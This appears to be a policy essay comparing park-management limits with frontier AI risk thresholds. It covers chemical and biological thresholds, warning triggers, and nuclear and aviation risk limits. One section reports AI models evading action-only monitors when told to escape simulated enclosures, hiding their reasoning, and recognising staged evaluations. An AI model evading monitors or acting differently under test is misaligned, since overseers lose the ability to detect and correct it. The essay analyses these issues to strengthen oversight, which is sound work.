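A developer has an advantage over a park manager because it can test a model before anyone uses it, while rangers measure a meadow that visitors are already walking on. A jump between two models does no damage if testers detect it in time, so the margin mainly has to cover the chance that the tests miss something.

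That chance may be considerable. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous version, agreed that the model was probably below the threshold. But it found that the conclusion relied heavily on subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. In one automated test, human participants had an estimated two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability. Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it had shared a version of the model with outsiders to assess other risks.

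The threshold's wording also creates a bias toward concluding that a model hasn't crossed it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay from June 2026, notes that a company needs evidence about nearly the whole process of making a weapon to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but can cite a single missing step to conclude that it hasn't. Nobody can ethically test the whole process, so the evidence will usually seem incomplete. As with voting errors, who bears the risk from this uncertainty depends on who has the burden of proof.

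Anthropic also changed the threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording concerns whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic said the revision tracks the danger more closely. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording excludes other ways a model might help. The following month, in *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic judged a new model to be below the revised threshold but found the decision much less clear than before. The new definition may well be better, but when a company revises a definition shortly before a close decision, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has corrected the standard or relaxed it.

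### Would the warning compel anyone to act?

The court in the Yosemite case objected to a warning that left managers free to do nothing. Anthropic did act on its warnings, applying expanded biological safeguards to Fable 5 and later models even though it had judged them below the threshold for novel weapons. This was a better response than the Selway-Bitterroot's managers gave to many of their violations. But no published trigger required the safeguards, so the company could have chosen differently on the same evidence.

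The June essay proposes intermediate warning levels to close this gap. A company would commit in advance to specific protections if, for example, a trial showed that a model had cut the time for one difficult step by a stated amount, or that people needed to correct it less often. Partial evidence would then count in favour of caution, and the company would have to justify not acting. In the November exercise, the rule might have required outside review if the model saved 10 working days, and required the company to suspend access to Mythos if it saved 20. A saving of 15 days would then have made the review compulsory.

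These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to choose, since a team can save 15 days on routine reading without getting any closer to a weapon. Too many triggers could also lead staff to treat warnings as a formality. Still, publishing even a poor trigger in advance lets critics correct it, when otherwise they could only dispute a judgment made after the results arrive.

### When the monitoring gets worse

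The method is harder to apply to loss of control because it depends on monitoring AI systems that may evade monitoring. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

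A fall in recorded incidents could be misleading. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 attempts to get around their restrictions, and monitors catch 90% of them, recording 900. The next year there are 1,500 attempts, but the monitors catch only half, recording 750. A manager who set a standard for recorded incidents would see an improvement of one sixth, even though undetected attempts had risen from 100 to 750.

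A standard for the monitors would avoid this. Testers could stage known violations and require the monitors to catch, say, 95% of them. If the monitors caught fewer, the company would have to cut its agents off from the internet until it had restored the rate. This is a good precursor because it can trigger while the company still has some oversight. But a model might recognise a staged test and behave differently in it. Anthropic's Risk Report lists as a limitation that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes.

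Another precursor is how much AI speeds up AI development, since faster development leaves people less time to find faults. In September, Anthropic said that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of pace due to AI. In November, METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's judgment on biology but objected to its decision that Mythos 5.2 remained below the threshold for automated research. If the limit is a doubling, METR's main estimate is just below it and its high estimate is above it.

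Governments have not yet based requirements on such measurements. AISI warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now emerge during development, before release. AISI is working with developers on best practice but is not seeking to mandate requirements.

### How nuclear and aviation regulators chose a number

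Other industries also run small risks of disaster, and some of their regulators express limits as probabilities. Britain's nuclear regulator uses an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 and a lower limit of 1 in a million. The Health and Safety Executive, then responsible for nuclear safety, published guidance on tolerable risk in 1988 after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell recommended it.

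Koessler and colleagues trace the duty to keep risks between these limits "as low as reasonably practicable" to a 1974 British law, and report that American aerospace and international shipping have since adopted it. Under this duty, an operator may have to make a $10 million upgrade that prevents $5 million worth of harm, even though an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it. The operator can refuse only if the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics complain that the duty is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation.

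This duty fits catastrophic risk better than LAC does. For a worn campsite, it is reasonable to spare visitors heavy restrictions while conditions are well within the standard. But when a risk estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten, being within the limit is weak evidence of safety, so there is good reason to keep reducing the risk where practical.

Aviation shows how regulators can derive a very low risk limit. The American limit of one in a billion per flight-hour appears in Federal Aviation Administration guidance from 1988, and European guidance on the same kind of rule explains the arithmetic. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such system-caused accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible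 failures of this severity, and divided by 100 to get the limit for each one. The limit therefore depends on an accident record, a rough assumption about the number of possible failures, and a judgment that the past level of safety was good enough.

No manufacturer demonstrates this by flying, because by the rule used for voting errors it would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 60 years for a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year. Engineers instead measure how often parts fail and combine the results. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

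AI developers can't yet do the same, partly because their safeguards are not independent. Suppose a filter misses 1 dangerous request in 100, and a later review misses 1 in 100 of those. Together they should miss 1 in 10,000. But if one faulty setting disables both for 1% of conversations, about 1 dangerous request in 100 gets through. Anthropic's lapse was similar, since one setting switched off both the filters and the logs. Unlike metal fatigue, attackers also look for the weakest point and share what they find. And companies replace models within months, before a long record can accumulate.

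Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions about AI without determining them. They also warn that a strict numerical limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. But they note that regulators in other industries very rarely use thresholds in words, such as proceeding only if the risk is "low". Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A reader can't tell from those words whether the estimate doubled or grew tenfold.

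In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. If developers reported such cases in a common format, analysts could begin to estimate how many people try to use AI for this purpose, which is one of the unknown quantities in the risk model above, although they would be counting only the people the companies had caught.

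### The case for an absolute prohibition

Some people want to avoid the calculation altogether. The journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The campaign leaves the list of prohibitions to governments, but its examples include giving AI systems control of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human approval.

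The best reason for a ban is that some harms are irreversible. A regulator who sets too loose a limit on chatbot errors can tighten it the next year, but may never get the chance to correct a limit on extinction risk. A ban is also harder to erode gradually. If each model is judged only by how much risk it adds to the previous one, every model can pass while the total risk grows. A ban on letting AI control the launch of nuclear weapons can't be eroded in such small steps. A ban that binds every developer would also address the fear of reckless rivals that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

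The main objection is that nobody can guarantee an outcome. A government can forbid AI-made epidemics, but any model useful in biology has some chance of contributing to one. The government must either ban such models or allow a negligible chance, which sets a risk threshold and still requires it to define "negligible". A ban on conduct, such as connecting an AI system to missiles, doesn't have this problem because a general can decline to do it.

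Bans can also cause harm. Much of the knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous also helps researchers design vaccines, so a ban could hurt patients waiting for a treatment, who are an affected group too. Absolute rules can also conflict. A government might forbid any model that can break into a hospital's network and also require hospitals to find every serious security flaw, then discover that such a model is the best way to find them. It would then have to rank the rules, and the lower one would no longer be absolute.

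Critics also doubt that countries would obey red lines. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but included no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining. The treaty still gave other governments a clear rule to invoke once they learned of the violation. An AI agreement without inspections might do the same, but that would help little if the first violation caused an irreversible catastrophe.

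Red lines therefore suit deliberate choices best. For harms that nobody intends, or that criminals cause against a developer's wishes, a prohibition also needs a precursor standard to support it. For example, a rule could prohibit developers from giving the public a model that enables a small group to build a mass-casualty weapon. Regulators would then specify which test results count as a violation, how large a safety margin developers must leave, and what they must switch off when a model enters that margin. Affected groups could negotiate over the margin without reopening the prohibition.

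### Which goal gives way in company policy

Anthropic's current policy puts safety ahead of access to a finished model. Williams and Freund explain that the protections the company promises to keep, whatever its competitors do, include filters and access controls. A biologist who uses Fable may therefore be denied a harmless answer or have to apply for Mythos.

The order is different when Anthropic decides whether to keep developing more capable models. Its strictest measures for that decision are only recommendations for the whole industry. If its models reach its threshold for sabotage by AI, the company promises to describe what they can do and how it monitors them, which is useful to outsiders but doesn't limit the danger.

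The promised protections also govern the company's actions rather than the resulting conditions. Suppose filters fail against 0.5% of malicious groups, and a new model makes each group that gets through ten times more likely to succeed. The risk rises tenfold even though the company has kept its promise. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's judgments of the remaining risk come closer to a standard for conditions, but both companies may take rivals' models into account.

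Development therefore takes priority over limiting risk whenever a rival is close behind, although companies may still choose to stop, as OpenAI did for part of its work in August. To put limiting risk first, a policy would have to name a level of remaining risk, or of a precursor, at which development stops even if competitors continue. Companies have explained why they won't promise this alone. A regulator could require it of all developers in its jurisdiction at once, but would need an agreement with other governments to cover developers elsewhere.
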